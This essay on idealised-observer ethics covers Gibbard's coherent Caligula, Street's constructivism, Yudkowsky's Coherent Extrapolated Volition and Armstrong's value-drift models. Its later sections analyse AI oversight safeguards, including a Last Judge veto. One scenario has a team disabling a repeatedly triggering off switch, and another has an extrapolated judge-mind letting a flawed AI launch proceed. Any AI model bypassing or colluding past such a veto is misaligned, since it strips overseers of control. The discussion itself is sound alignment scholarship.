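Korsgaard began from the fact that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons. They find these reasons in their identities, for instance as parents or soldiers. These identities matter to them only because they are human beings who need some identity to live by, so in valuing anything they also value their own humanity. She then argued that reasons are public, like the meanings of words, and cannot have force for one person alone. Anyone who values her own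 humanity must therefore value other people's too.

Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula aims to maximise the suffering of others. He knows all the facts, reasons perfectly and is satisfied with his aim when he reflects on it. He could accept that his own humanity gives him reasons but still reject Korsgaard's last step. He understands why his victims want the pain to stop, but this gives him no wish to stop it, much as a chess player can see why her opponent wants to save his queen without wanting to help him.

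It is hard to find an inconsistency in Caligula's preferences. Suppose three policies would cause 10, 50 and 90 units of suffering. A kind ruler ranks them from least suffering to most, and Caligula ranks them from most to least. Reversing a consistent ranking always gives another consistent ranking. When the results are uncertain, the kind ruler picks the policy with the lowest expected suffering and Caligula picks the one with the highest, and the standard axioms of rational choice allow both.

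More information would not make the cruel ruler kinder either. If both rulers learn of a new painkiller, the kind one will distribute it and the cruel one will ban it. He would also meet the requirement of vivid understanding, since a torturer is more effective if he can picture exactly what his victim feels. John Newton's years as a slave-ship captain show that vivid knowledge does not always make real people compassionate.

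The historical Caligula, who ruled Rome from 37 to 41 CE, is poor evidence that such a person could exist. The biographer Suetonius, who wrote about eighty years later and was hostile to him, says that he liked executioners to use many small wounds so that the victim could feel himself dying. But Suetonius also says that Caligula hid under his bed during thunderstorms and was devoted to a racehorse. His cruelty was one passion among many, and he seems to have had very little coherence. Hume had imagined an absolutely spiteful creature whose feelings were all the opposite of ours, but doubted that one existed.

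Philosophers had invented other coherent eccentrics before Gibbard. Rawls described an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and concluded that counting grass is what is good for him. Most people can accept that conclusion. Derek Parfit's hedonist cares about pain as other people do, unless it will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, even though the man has made no mistake about the facts.

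If Parfit is right, rationality requires more than information and consistency. One suggestion is that rational people also avoid arbitrary exceptions in their aims, as scientists avoid them in their theories. This would rule out the man who ignores Tuesdays, but it would do little to exclude Caligula, whose aim is about as simple as the kind ruler's.

### Kelly and McGrath's monstrous equilibrium

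Caligula wants people to suffer, but he need not think it morally right. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath asked in 2010 whether reflective equilibrium could also support monstrous moral judgements. They imagined someone whose considered judgements include the belief that people are sometimes required to kill at random. He is calm, has no doubts and gains nothing from the belief. He compares the belief with principles and rival theories, makes every adjustment that seems right to him and ends with perfectly coherent views.

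Kelly and McGrath thought his belief would still be unreasonable, even though he had followed the method without error. They concluded that the quality of the result depends on whether the person starts from reasonable judgements. Rawls's conditions do not ensure this, because a calm and disinterested person can still start from dreadful judgements.

The method rules out slightly more than the example suggests. If people ought to use it but cannot do so when they are frightened, a code that kept everyone in terror would make its own justification impossible. Random killing on a large scale might well have that effect. But killings that were rare, secret or confined to a despised minority would leave most people calm enough to reflect. In the invented country where citizens would approve of killing everyone who reaches seventy-five, younger citizens might discuss the practice quite calmly.

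A defender of reflective equilibrium such as Knight, who already treats the method as fallible, can accept all this. The method may be the best way to think about morality and still sometimes lead to a terrible conclusion. People who find such a conclusion intolerable cannot dismiss their reaction merely because careful reasoning led to the conclusion.

### The dilemma of thin and thick idealisation

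A thin idealisation, which corrects only false beliefs and inconsistencies, does not exclude Caligula because he has neither. If a theory defines what is good relative to each person as whatever their idealised self would value, then torture is good relative to him. If the theory instead counts only what all idealised people would agree on, his disagreement can rule out any claim, including the claim that torture is wrong.

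A thick idealisation could exclude the coherent villain by making him compassionate, but a designer who admired Caligula could use the same method to make everyone cruel. If compassion is included because it is good, its goodness does not come from the approval of idealised people, and the theory has assumed part of what it was meant to explain.

Firth's observer does not fit neatly on either side. An ordinary Caligula might not count as disinterested, because he exempts himself from the suffering he wants for others. But a man who wanted everybody to suffer equally, himself included, could be informed, disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. He would fail only Firth's requirement that the observer be normal in other respects, since most people have some sympathy for others. Whether cruelty is wrong would then depend on what human beings happen to be like.

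Normality is an uncomfortable thing for Firth to rely on, because normal Romans filled the arenas to watch people die. The philosopher Seneca went to a midday show expecting light entertainment but found plain killing, and he wrote that being in the crowd had made him crueller. Firth could reply that the spectators lacked his ideal observer's vivid grasp of what the victims felt. Perhaps that grasp would have changed most of them, but he gave no evidence that it would.

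In 2005 David Enoch asked why anyone should idealise at all, and his question leads to the same dilemma. Some philosophers answer it by comparing value to colour. Being red may consist in looking red to normal viewers in daylight, but a tomato that looks different under a yellow street lamp has not changed colour. So a property can depend on some of people's responses without depending on all of them. On this view, people can misjudge what is good much as they can misjudge the tomato's colour.

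The comparison with colour shows that a theory of this kind can allow for error, but not which responses it should count. People accept daylight as the standard for judging colour because it is convenient and because nearly everyone sees much the same colours in it. But Caligula would reject any conditions that made him kinder, and he has no practical reason to adopt them for the sake of agreement.

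Thick idealisation is still useful despite the dilemma. Nearly everyone agrees that a bribed judge is worse than an impartial one, including people who disagree about which side should win, and they can use this shared ideal to settle disputed cases. However, they cannot use it to explain to someone who does not care about impartiality why he should.

### Convergence among rational people

Michael Smith avoids the problem by denying that Caligula could be fully rational. But the historical agreement he cites as evidence is among human beings, who are all social animals and mostly grow up depending on people who care for them. Even if every human being came to agree, a mind that started with different desires might not.

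Smith could argue that Caligula's desires would be more coherent and unified if he cared about other people, but it is not obvious why. A man with a single aim already has highly unified desires, and a second, conflicting aim would make them less unified. Anyone who thinks rationality includes concern for others needs to argue for it. Otherwise, they have made the idealisation thick without saying so.

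The claim is more plausible if Smith limits it to actual people, who usually have some concern for others that argument can extend. R. M. Hare had used this in 1963, when he imagined asking a Nazi what should happen if the Nazi himself turned out to be Jewish. Hare thought most Nazis would give up their principle if they pictured this seriously. A fanatic would answer that he and his family should then die too, and Hare could not refute him by appealing to consistency. Hare believed such fanatics were rare, but he had not tested this.

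Convergence among humans alone would also fall short of what Smith wanted. He thought moral reasons apply to every rational agent, whatever that agent desires. If people agree only because they share a certain psychology, their agreement gives no such reason to anyone who lacks it.

### Parfit's hope for agreement

Parfit was a moral realist and did not think that agreement makes anything right, but he worried that if people still disagreed under ideal conditions, it would be hard to believe that they could recognise moral truths at all. In *On What Matters* (2011), he claimed that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences.

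Parfit's claim depends on what counts as a distorting influence. Bribery and terror clearly do. But if enjoying other people's pain counts merely because it leads to the wrong conclusion, his claim becomes true by definition and gives no support to realism. Friedrich Nietzsche seemed to deny that suffering is bad in itself, and Parfit spent a chapter arguing that Nietzsche either did not really disagree or was not thinking under ideal conditions. Parfit may have been right about Nietzsche, but defenders of a theory that requires everyone to agree will need a similar explanation for each person who doesn't.

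As a realist, Parfit did not have to persuade Caligula, because he could say that Caligula fails to see that suffering is bad. Sharon Street later argued that if countless coherent outlooks are possible and only one matches an independent moral truth, people who assume that theirs is the right one are like lottery ticket-holders who assume that they have won. Realists reply that lottery tickets have equal odds by design, and nobody has shown that "suffering is bad" and "suffering is good" were equally likely to be true. This fairly answers the charge that the realists' own view is improbable, but it does not show that actual people would converge on that view. Nobody has been able to test this by putting people under Parfit's conditions.

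### Street's defence of the eccentrics

Street accepted that an ideally coherent Caligula would have good reason to torture people, a conclusion other philosophers had tried to avoid. On her theory, a version of constructivism, a judgement about reasons is correct for a person if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. Her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* allows that coherent eccentrics are possible and that they make no mistake in valuing what they value.

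The philosopher Kenneth Walden describes the dispute between Korsgaard and Street as one about the source of such reasons. Korsgaard traces them to practical reason itself, which every agent shares, while Street, following Hume, traces them to the values that particular people happen to have. On Street's view, a person has no reason to prevent some pain or suffering if nothing in their values counts against it.

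Street thought that this sounds absurd mainly because people do not imagine the eccentrics thoroughly. Chappell (2009) explains in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* how Street examined Parfit's hedonist. Suppose that his preferences change at midnight, when Tuesday begins, and that he then regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day. His earlier selves are in effect plotting to make his Tuesday self suffer in their place. Described this way, he is no longer one man with an odd preference. Chappell thinks that Street missed a better reading of the case, but Street's method is also useful for Caligula. People tend to picture a human tyrant, who needs allies, fears death and was probably once fond of somebody. If his cruelty conflicts with any of these attachments, he is not ideally coherent. A man with none of them is more like a visitor from another planet,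 and it is less obvious that he has made a mistake.

Street also denied that we have to tolerate the coherent villain. Our own values give us every reason to stop him, and we can do so without convincing him or believing that he has made a mistake. A reader commenting on a 2013 post by the blogger exapologist summarised part of her reply as a request to set aside intuitions about language. In ordinary English, saying that a man has good reason to torture people sounds like taking his side, but Street meant only that torture follows from his values.

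This is probably the most candid of the three escapes, but it is designed for an imaginary agent, and actual people are much less coherent. A prison guard may enjoy hurting prisoners, adore his daughter and feel ashamed when she asks about his work. There may be several ways of making his values consistent, some kind and some cruel, and Street's theory does not settle what he has reason to do unless something in his own values favours one of them. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, raises five objections to what others have seen as the theory's strengths, such as its claim to make no substantive moral assumptions while still allowing people to be wrong about their own reasons. The example of an imaginary Caligula also does not show whether actual cruel people would remain cruel after careful reflection.

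Street's reply also depends on Caligula being someone else. We can condemn him because our values, made coherent, conflict with his. Some subjectivists strengthen this reply by stipulating that "good" refers to what the idealised selves of actual people would value, so that torture would be bad even in a world full of Caligulas. David Lewis considered this move in 1989 and thought that it made the worry harder to express without removing it.

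Neither move helps the citizens who learn that they themselves would come to approve of killing people at seventy-five. If the forecast is accurate and the idealisation is the correct one, they would approve of the killing from their considered standpoint and give up their present horror.

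## Coherent extrapolated volition and the shock of the future, 2004

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed building an AI powerful enough to reshape the world, which would work out what humanity would want under better conditions and then act on the answer. The philosophers who argued about Caligula did not expect anyone to carry out their idealisations, but if this AI predicted that people would come to approve of killing everyone who reaches seventy-five, the killings might actually happen.

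Yudkowsky thought that choosing a goal for this AI was easier than making it reliably pursue any chosen goal. He expected most careless designers to kill everyone. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. But a designer who solved the technical problem could still ruin the future by giving the AI a fixed list of moral principles, because the list would leave out much of what people care about and include some mistakes.

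Yudkowsky looked for a rule that did not depend on the designer being right. He imagined advising al-Qaeda programmers who were building such an AI and sincerely feared making a moral mistake. Neither side would accept advice to adopt the other's values. But each could advise the other to distrust its present opinions, to ask what it would think if it knew more, and to include everyone in the world. This is a good argument that the procedure is fair, but a weaker one that the result would be good, since each side accepts the procedure partly because it expects to be proved right, and they cannot both be right.

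### The four clauses

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond. It is in box B, but Fred thinks it is in box A and asks for that one. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, which is to get the diamond. Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to everyone alive and corrects much more than wrong guesses.

The AI would predict the wishes of people who differ from us in four ways. They know more, so they would not make Fred's mistake. They think faster, which Yudkowsky takes to include thinking better, as when someone given another week would see a simpler way to get what he wants. They are "more the people we wished we were". They have also "grown up farther together", so the AI has to predict how people would influence one another rather than what each would conclude alone. Yudkowsky hoped that growing up together would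 make them nicer.

The first two clauses are a thin idealisation. The third makes it thick, but in an unusual way, because the AI takes each person's ideals from that person. Someone who wishes she were more patient becomes more patient, whereas the designer does not decide that compassion is an improvement. This avoids building the designer's morality into the procedure, but it relies on people wishing for the right qualities. For example, a Red Guard who was ashamed of pitying his teacher would lose his pity under the same clause.

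The AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agreed, which is what "coherent" means in the name. The strength and clarity of wishes would count as well as the number of people who held them, so a strong and settled wish held by 10% of people could cancel a weak and confused one held by 60%. Where people's wishes conflicted, or depended on choices they had not yet made, the AI would leave the options open. If it found no agreement at all, it would shut down safely rather than guess.

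Yudkowsky gave two reasons to expect agreement. He thought many disputes rest on factual mistakes, which more knowledge would remove. He also thought hatreds cancel out while goodwill adds up. For example, Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well. The second reason is doubtful, because hatreds also add up when many people share a target. Antisemites in different European countries often hated each other's nations but shared a hatred of Jews.

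### Distance, and the man who wants to kill Steve

Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable it is. For example, the AI might predict only a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now, and how firm the steps leading to it are. At short distance, you would agree with the wish as soon as someone explained it. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

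He specifies that long distance means blank incomprehension, not outrage. People can understand a wish and still be appalled by it. A proposal to kill everyone at seventy-five is easy to understand, and if years of argument would persuade the citizens to accept it, it is only at medium distance. His measures would therefore give the AI no special reason for caution about many outcomes that people find intolerable.

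Yudkowsky's main example of medium distance is also about killing. Fred has decided to murder Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. An AI that inspects Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and has made up the justification. It also finds that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Such beings are a myth of Fred's people, but the AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger even after he stops believing in them. It also predicts that if his hatred diminished, he would repudiate the murder and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

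Exposing the false justification only shows Fred that he acts from hatred, and he may carry on anyway. He changes his mind because his hatred weakens, and the AI is allowed to weaken it only because Fred already wants to be rid of it. If he instead believed that a man must avenge insults, and despised his own hesitation as cowardice, the AI would predict what he would think with less fear. He might then kill Steve with a clear conscience and be horrified at the coward he used to be. Either version of Fred could look back in horror, so the horror does not show which of them has improved.

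Steve has some protection in the full proposal, because his wishes count too. Yudkowsky adds that he would not murder Steve whatever Fred's volition turned out to be, since he need not help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics.

Yudkowsky also thought that people should not override each other's stated wishes in this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that should settle the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. His reasons were that people are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. This rule would have condemned the Jacobins and the Bolsheviks. He exempted the AI because he expected it to predict far better than any politician and to lack the human urge to meddle.

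However, better predictions would not answer Isaiah Berlin's objection to the claim that people have consented to what others impose on them. Yudkowsky partly avoids this objection by denying that the AI's conclusions have any moral authority, and he says he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match them. But he also calls it silly to argue with your own extrapolated volition, because you would be resisting conclusions you would otherwise have reached.

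### America in 1800 and America in 2000

One purpose of the proposal was to discover wrongs that people do not yet recognise. Yudkowsky pointed out that slavery had once seemed normal, and asked which common practice of his own time would later look like a crime against humanity. His candidates included sending children to school, keeping chimpanzees in cages and letting people live without knowing the basic laws of physics. The AI would predict our later horror at such a practice and act on it now.

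He then imagined how the America of 2000 might horrify Americans of 1800. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had gone. Other white people would see the federal government forcing every state to accept that Black people were people, which they regarded as only the opinion of a few. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. The film *The Matrix* and the dancers on MTV would also disturb them.

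Yudkowsky concluded that something about the future is guaranteed to horrify us, "because things will get better". He suggested that people might abolish private property, legalise rape, or transfer everyone's mind to a computer whether they like it or not. He meant these as illustrations of how shocking some change is bound to be, not as predictions or recommendations.

"Guaranteed" is too strong, since the future could be better mainly because people get what they already want, such as cures for diseases. But over centuries he is probably right. An accurate preview of today's attitudes to interracial marriage would have upset most Americans in 1958.

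His examples are very different from one another, though. A visitor from 1800 would have found the dancers unfamiliar and perhaps disgusting. Many people condemned interracial marriage on principle, and their principle was wrong. People also condemn rape on principle, but the comparison with 1800 gives no reason to think that this principle is wrong. Even if a good future would contain something shocking, it does not follow that any particular shocking thing could be part of a good future.

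The choice of dates also matters. A German of 1900 shown 1942 would have been rightly horrified by the death camps. Bad futures horrify people at least as reliably as good ones do, so even if every good future is sure to contain something that horrifies people, their horror does not show that the future is good.

Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. Americans in 1800 might have used one to prevent interracial marriage, and perhaps to keep slavery. Germans before the Nazi era could have used one to prevent the camps. He did not settle the question. He thought it was a serious matter for programmers to look at the outcome in advance, because they might block something good, but equally serious to start the AI without anyone looking.

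### Warnings and commands

In the first version of his design, Yudkowsky gave our distant selves more power to stop things than to start them. He imagined an 80% chance that they would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. That chance would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to make people fill their lives with cheesecake.

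This rule would help the citizens who face death at seventy-five. Yudkowsky tied it to how much of the future a wish rules out. The AI would need little agreement to prevent one narrow kind of future, but a great deal to force humanity into one. A ban on old age would exclude nearly every future that people now hope for, so it would need a great deal of agreement even if the killings were presented as a warning that nobody should live past seventy-five.

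Two days after writing this, he changed his mind about where the rule belonged. He decided he had confused two tasks, describing a good place to live and designing a process to ask people what they want. He called the process an initial dynamic, meaning that its first job was to find out what people would like to replace it with. A rule that made change difficult would protect whatever the programmers had written first, including their mistakes, and a requirement to compromise would be almost impossible to remove because removing it would itself take a compromise. He therefore moved the rule to a list of things humanity might choose later. He allowed that it might return to the initial design if it did not create too much inertia. Vetoes by distant selves still appear in his answers to questions at the end.

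### A selfish majority and the missing bill of rights

Yudkowsky now thought that a large enough majority might need the power to rewrite the process completely. He also considered what would follow if only 20% of humanity turned out to be nice, or to care about being nice, when the AI extrapolated them. The other 80% might vote to let anyone with a computer create innocent conscious beings and torture them. The voters would lose nothing, and the victims could not object because they would not exist yet. The 80% might also take away the vote of the 20%, or make sure that they grew up selfish too. He wrote that this was "a real possibility" under his proposal as he then understood it.

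His original rule would have given the 20% a better chance, because it was meant to make agreement easier to block than to create. Without it, they depend on the majority being better than he feared. He thought it unlikely that most people have no wish to be better, but admitted this was a hunch and worthless as evidence.

A correspondent, Christian Rovner, said the possibility made him uncomfortable. Yudkowsky replied that Rovner was probably uncomfortable because he thought some things are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them, while the proposal made them subject to a vote. Yudkowsky still refused to write in a bill of rights. He argued that the AI could learn what counts as an inalienable right only from human beings, so a programmer who settled the matter in advance would be taking over the world. He expected that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.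 He guessed that humanity would adopt a bill of rights once the AI had found out what people wanted, and might even make it permanent.

American history gives some support to Yudkowsky's case against writing a fixed list of rights into an AI. In 1857 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on slavery in western territories, partly on the grounds that the Bill of Rights protected property. An AI that enforced that reading for ever would have been a catastrophe. But leaving rights out is also a choice, as he partly admits when he writes that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision. If he got seven rights out of ten correct, leaving out all ten would avoid three mistakes but expose people to seven dangers. Whether that is wise depends on how bad each mistake would be and whether anyone could correct it later.

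### Whether a Last Judge could work

When people worried about such outcomes, Yudkowsky repeatedly offered a Last Judge as a safeguard. Before the programmers irrevocably started the AI, one tolerant, broad-minded person would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no, but could not ask for changes. Yudkowsky thought the programmers had no right to steer the future but could always decline to launch the AI. He was not sure a judge was necessary, and left that question to a future theory of how to verify such an AI.

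A judge would be very good at catching some failures. Nobody would need moral insight to see that something had gone wrong in a solar system full of smiley faces. Yudkowsky thought failures of this kind were the most likely, so being able to catch them is a real advantage.

The judge is much less reliable when the predicted future contains people who defend what horrifies him. Yudkowsky described an AI that decides what to do with infants by extrapolating only each infant's own wishes. A six-month-old has no wish to become an ordinary adult, so the AI might turn it into a completely different kind of mind. The judge would see weeping parents and read scholarly philosophical justifications. Yudkowsky opposed doing this to infants, but said that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get them all right.

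By Yudkowsky's own argument, even a good future would horrify the judge. If the judge rejects every future that horrifies him, he will reject good and bad ones alike. But if he has read the paper and learned to expect horror, he may approve the death camps.

The judge can still be useful if bad futures horrify him more often than good ones do. Suppose the AI predicts 1,000 futures, of which 900 are good and 100 are bad. An easily shocked judge rejects 95 of the bad ones and 540 of the good ones. His rejection is weak evidence that a future is bad, since only about 15% of the futures he rejects are. But of the 365 he approves, only 5 are bad, about 1.4%, compared with 10% of all the predicted futures. A more tolerant judge might reject 50 bad futures and only 90 good ones. He approves 450 more good futures than the first judge, but about 5.8% of those he approves are bad.

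Which judge is better depends on what happens after a judge rejects a future. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would then be no worse off than before. But he also expected other people to build an AI that would kill everyone, and if they might do so soon, rejecting a good future could be disastrous. He would let the programmers try again with a different starting point, but thought three tries should be the limit. A judge who rejects fifteen versions and approves the sixteenth has helped to choose the future according to his present tastes.

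A judge horrified by most outcomes also creates a practical danger. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a LessWrong post, Thomas Cederborg imagines a sensible team whose off switch keeps triggering. The team concludes that the switch is probably faulty and, fearing that a rival will launch something worse, disables it and goes ahead. If Yudkowsky is right that good futures horrify people, the team might have sound reasons to ignore the judge even when his objection was correct.

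### What later versions changed

Yudkowsky returned to the proposal in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital with additions as late as 2023. He no longer considered it suitable for the first very powerful AI, which he thought should do a simpler, more limited job. People could agree in advance to try extrapolating humanity's volition later, he argued, once they were out of immediate danger.

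He also changed how each person would be idealised. They would know more, consider more arguments, understand themselves better, and have somewhat more self-control. This is closer to a thin idealisation than the 2004 version, although he acknowledges that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. For disagreements between people, he favoured a bargaining process like a parliament's, in which a small group could spend most of its influence on the issue it cared about most. In 2023 he conceded that one version of this process had a flaw, which Cederborg describes in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*.

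The veto remained a problem. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines ancient Greeks who build the AI and are horrified when its prediction shows a future without glorious deaths in combat. If they look at the prediction, they will be tempted to override it, but if they don't, a fault in the AI may turn their world into paperclips. One possible compromise he suggests is to have a volunteer look at the outcome in a room rigged with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing that would help them steer the outcome.

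Yudkowsky proposed a further safeguard against the selfish majority, now supposed to be 90% of humanity. The AI would extrapolate everyone, then separately extrapolate the project's contributors, who could approve or reject the whole result. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors would vote again, and if they still said no, the AI would shut down. Yudkowsky argued that people who would disregard everyone else, given the chance, could not fairly complain about being left out.

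This is a substantial retreat from 2004, when he wrote that anyone who tampered with the procedure to get the right result might as well abandon it. The fallback requires some concern for others and excludes people who lack it, whether or not they wish they had it. It is a thick but modest idealisation chosen by the designer, and it would exclude Caligula. It also gives the contributors a power that nobody else has.

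The contributors who vote are the extrapolated selves of the people who built the AI, so their verdict does not depend on what horrifies people today. This avoids the trouble with the Greeks, but if the extrapolation makes people worse, it may make the contributors worse in the same way, and they would then approve what it had done to everyone else. Cederborg raises a similar problem in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, where he treats the judge as an extrapolated person. He imagines programmers who mean to extrapolate a man called Steve and give the resulting mind a veto over the launch. But they have misunderstood what a human mind is, so the procedure starts from something importantly different from Steve. The resulting mind sees what is wrong with the AI, but it also knows that it did not come from a human being, and it lets the launch go ahead because it is too uncomfortable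 about blocking a human project. Steve would not have stopped the launch either, because he does not understand the problem.

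## How approved steps can lead where no one would have agreed to go, 2008–2024

Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that acts on what humanity would want if, among other things, people were more like the people they wish to be. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote on the forum LessWrong that he saw no reason to trust even his own extrapolated volition. He was worried about value drift. His values might change step by step, with each version of him approving of the next, until he wanted something that would appal the person he was at the start.

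### Seven Armstrongs

Armstrong 1 wants to care more about other people. Armstrong 2 goes further and makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and more altruistic towards animals. Armstrong 3 wonders why humans should count for more than animals, and decides to care equally about every creature that can feel. Armstrong 4 worries that nobody can say exactly which creatures those are, and extends his concern to all living things. Armstrong 5 notices that viruses blur the line between living and non-living, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. Armstrong 6 reflects that there may be beauty in anything, and values everything. Armstrong 7 is distressed to see animals eating one another and destroying valuable rocks. He concludes that he should try to end all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

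Armstrong did not think this would happen, but he thought something like it could. He gave Armstrong 7's values no credit for having grown out of his own, since torture could also make him accept almost any values. He considered the objection that, unlike torture, the path to Armstrong 7 is one he would want to follow. He answered that, now that he knew where the path led, he had to change it. He was not sure which step to give up, since becoming more altruistic, altering his own motives and learning more all sounded good to him. He proposed that his initial values should dominate whenever they conflict sharply with later ones.

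Commenters on the post disagreed about where the sequence goes wrong. One blamed the first step, because "more altruism" sounds admirable without saying what will change. Another blamed the last, because the earlier steps at least had reasons behind them. A third imagined a man showing the sequence to an AI as an example of what to avoid. The AI asks which step it should have forbidden, and by what rule. The man does not know, and asks the AI to make him a little smarter so he can work it out. The AI then asks for a rule for deciding which ways of making him smarter are safe.

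The most promising reply was that altruism is not good in itself and needs a reason why some things deserve concern and others do not. If the reason is that pleasure is good and pain is bad, concern should extend to people and the higher animals but not to viruses, plants or rocks. Armstrong 4 would then be mistaken. He is right that the line around sentient creatures is blurred, but it doesn't follow that all living things are equally sentient.

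This ground would stop the slide towards caring about rocks, but not every slide. Armstrong mentions that he might also end up a negative utilitarian, someone who cares only about reducing suffering. Such a person might decide that the surest way to do that is to end all sentient life. A later self might also replace the ground, as Armstrong 3 replaced the idea that human beings matter most.

Another commenter thought that Armstrong 1 should judge the reasoning at each step and ignore how strange the conclusion looks, because he may not have noticed that his present values already imply things he would find even more absurd. Population ethics gives this some support. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and others have proved that every theory of how many people there should be, and how well off, must violate at least one condition that almost everyone finds obvious, so a person who rejects every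 theory with an intolerable implication will have none left. But this does not show that Armstrong 1 should ignore the conclusion. An engineer whose long calculation implies that a bridge should weigh less than a feather has good reason to check it again, even if she cannot yet find the error.

### A model of gradual change

A toy model shows how small changes add up. It represents a person's values as an arrow on a flat page and measures the agreement between two sets of values by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the model, each self accepts any successor whose values have a cosine of at least 0.95 with its own. Each step in the table turns the arrow by 15 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.966, so every self accepts the next.

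| Turns of 15° | Total change | Cosine with the previous self | Cosine with the first self |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15° | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| 2 | 30° | 0.966 | 0.866 |
| 4 | 60° | 0.966 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 90° | 0.966 | 0 |
| 12 | 180° | 0.966 | −1 |

After six turns the person's values have nothing in common with the original ones, and after twelve he wants the opposite of what he first wanted. A stricter test only slows this down. If each self requires a cosine of at least 0.99 between its values and the next self's, each turn can be at most about 8 degrees, but the values can still reverse in 23 turns.

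The turns add up this fast because they all go the same way. If each turn went left or right on a coin flip, the average cosine with the first self after twelve turns would still be 0.66. The seven Armstrongs keep turning in one direction because each of them wants more of the same quality. A person who corrects unrelated mistakes one at a time should therefore drift less than one who keeps pursuing a single ideal.

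Armstrong's remedy amounts to comparing each successor with the first self as well as with the previous one. If the cosine with the first self must also be at least 0.95, values can never move more than about 18 degrees from where they began, and the second turn in the table fails the test. But the rule would also block large reforms. John Newton took more than thirty years to go from commanding slave ships to condemning the trade in print. If his values moved more than 18 degrees, the rule would have blocked that change. Another commenter imagined an eighteenth-century white man who refuses to give Black people rights because he foresees, correctly, that the same reasons would lead to rights for women.

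One compromise in the discussion was to limit the number of steps to two or three and let the person at the end of those steps decide whether to raise the limit. In the model, three steps of the largest permitted size would turn a person's values by about 55 degrees. That leaves more room for reform but just as much extra room for corruption, because the rule measures only how far values move, not whether they improve. If the person at the end can keep raising the limit, the drift can continue.

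Another proposal was to let Armstrong 1 and Armstrong 7 debate, and to accept the later values only if Armstrong 1 was convinced. This would permit large changes, but Armstrong 7 might be clever enough to convince him of anything, and might see nothing wrong with hypnosis. The proposer then banned any method that either side would regard as manipulation if he had all the facts. Somebody pointed out that "all the facts" must mean the morally relevant ones, and that if the AI could already identify those, the debate would have little left to settle.

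### The order in which arguments come

The seven Armstrongs also raise a problem about luck. If Armstrong 3 had read a book about human rights before he started wondering about animals, he might have taken another route. Reflection is path dependent when its end point depends on the order and setting in which arguments and experiences come.

People had raised this problem in 2008, when Yudkowsky published *The Meaning of Right*, an essay on what moral words refer to. He argued that when he calls something right, he is applying a huge standard that he could never write down, which covers people's survival, their happiness, their control over their own lives, and much else. If somebody slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would still be wrong, because "right" refers to this standard and not to whatever he comes to want. So far this is a good defence against drift, since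 Armstrong 7 cannot make it right to end life merely by wanting to. But Yudkowsky included in the standard all the arguments that would persuade him if he heard them, so he could regard his present values as an approximation to the morality he would hold after hearing everything.

A reader called Marcello replied that there might be no such morality, even for one person. Which arguments you come to trust could depend on the order you hear them in and your mood at the time. When two parts of your mind conflict over a moral dilemma, which one wins might depend on whether you have just had coffee. He asked what Yudkowsky would do if reflection could lead to several conclusions, or never reach one.

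Suppose a student hears two convincing lectures, one arguing that all suffering matters equally and the other that only beings who can make agreements have moral claims. She is persuaded by whichever she hears first and judges the second by its standards, so the order of the lectures can change what she ends up believing. If she hears the lecture on suffering first, she will probably think the second lecturer has overlooked babies and animals. If she hears the one on agreements first, she may think the second lecturer has confused pity with justice.

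A mathematical model called the Pólya urn shows that reflection can lead to a stable view that could have been almost anything. Imagine a woman who starts with two stories in mind, one about kindness and one about cruelty. She repeatedly recalls one of her stories at random, looks for another of the same kind and adds it to her stock. By the time she has 100 stories, every possible number of kind ones from 1 to 99 is equally likely. The proportion changes little after that, so she may feel that she has reached a considered view of human nature. A copy of her that started in the same state could feel equally sure of the opposite view. That a person's values have stopped changing is therefore weak evidence that she would have reached them by another route.

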